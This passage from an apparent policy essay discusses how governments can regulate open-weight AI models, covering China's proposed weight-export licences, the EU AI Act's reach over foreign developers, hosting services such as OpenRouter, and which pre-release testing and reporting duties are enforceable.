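Most developers of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the rules that bind them matter more than another American disclosure law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover open models, but the Centre for Future Generations found that the rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights, not dangerous abilities.

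On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to require a licence to export the weights of advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on one of several measures. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, with 2.8 trillion weights, but the rule wouldn't cover technology that is already public. Developers therefore have a reason to publish their next models before the rule takes effect.

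Registration of such exports became compulsory immediately, but it is unclear whether publishing weights online counts as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open release. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that the restrictions would not cover access through websites and apps, and that the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

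The proposal seems mainly meant to protect Chinese technology and state security, but it would also let the Chinese government refuse an open release in advance, which the US government has no settled power to do. If China came to fear an AI-assisted epidemic, it could use the same licences to require biological testing.

Governments have less power over developers based abroad. The AI Act applies to a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, and the Commission can fine it. But a company with no European customers or assets could ignore the fine, and Europeans could still download its model from a site elsewhere. An American victim who won a lawsuit against the developer would also have trouble collecting, since Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments.

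Western governments have power over the companies that distribute Chinese models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different models. A rule that made hosts check models for dangerous biological abilities would therefore affect many users, but not an attacker who ran the weights himself.

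A ban on all Chinese open models would be a poor way to use this power. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a version hosted in Europe. Such a ban would also cover thousands of harmless models, but not an American model as dangerous as a banned Chinese one.

### Which duties a government can enforce

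A government can most easily enforce duties on companies that have offices, customers and money in its jurisdiction. It can make them test a model, show the results to an independent examiner and wait for a decision before they release it. These duties leave records that an inspector can check, and a court can still block the release at that stage.

Authorities can enforce incident reporting only when they can show that the developer knew about the incident. SB 53 helps by giving some protection to employees who report concealment. A duty to warn health authorities about a newly discovered danger would work in much the same way. Governments can also make hosts take down a dangerous copy if someone has tested it and can identify it.

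The law can make a developer compensate victims who prove their case, up to the value of the company and its insurance. A duty to monitor every user or recall every copy isn't enforceable, and a law that included one would amount to a ban on open release.

Even the duties before release depend on the government knowing that a release is coming. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 11 days before it published the weights, which is too little time for a serious biological test. European law requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, and they can learn this before training ends. If developers comply, the Commission could have months instead of days to examine a model.
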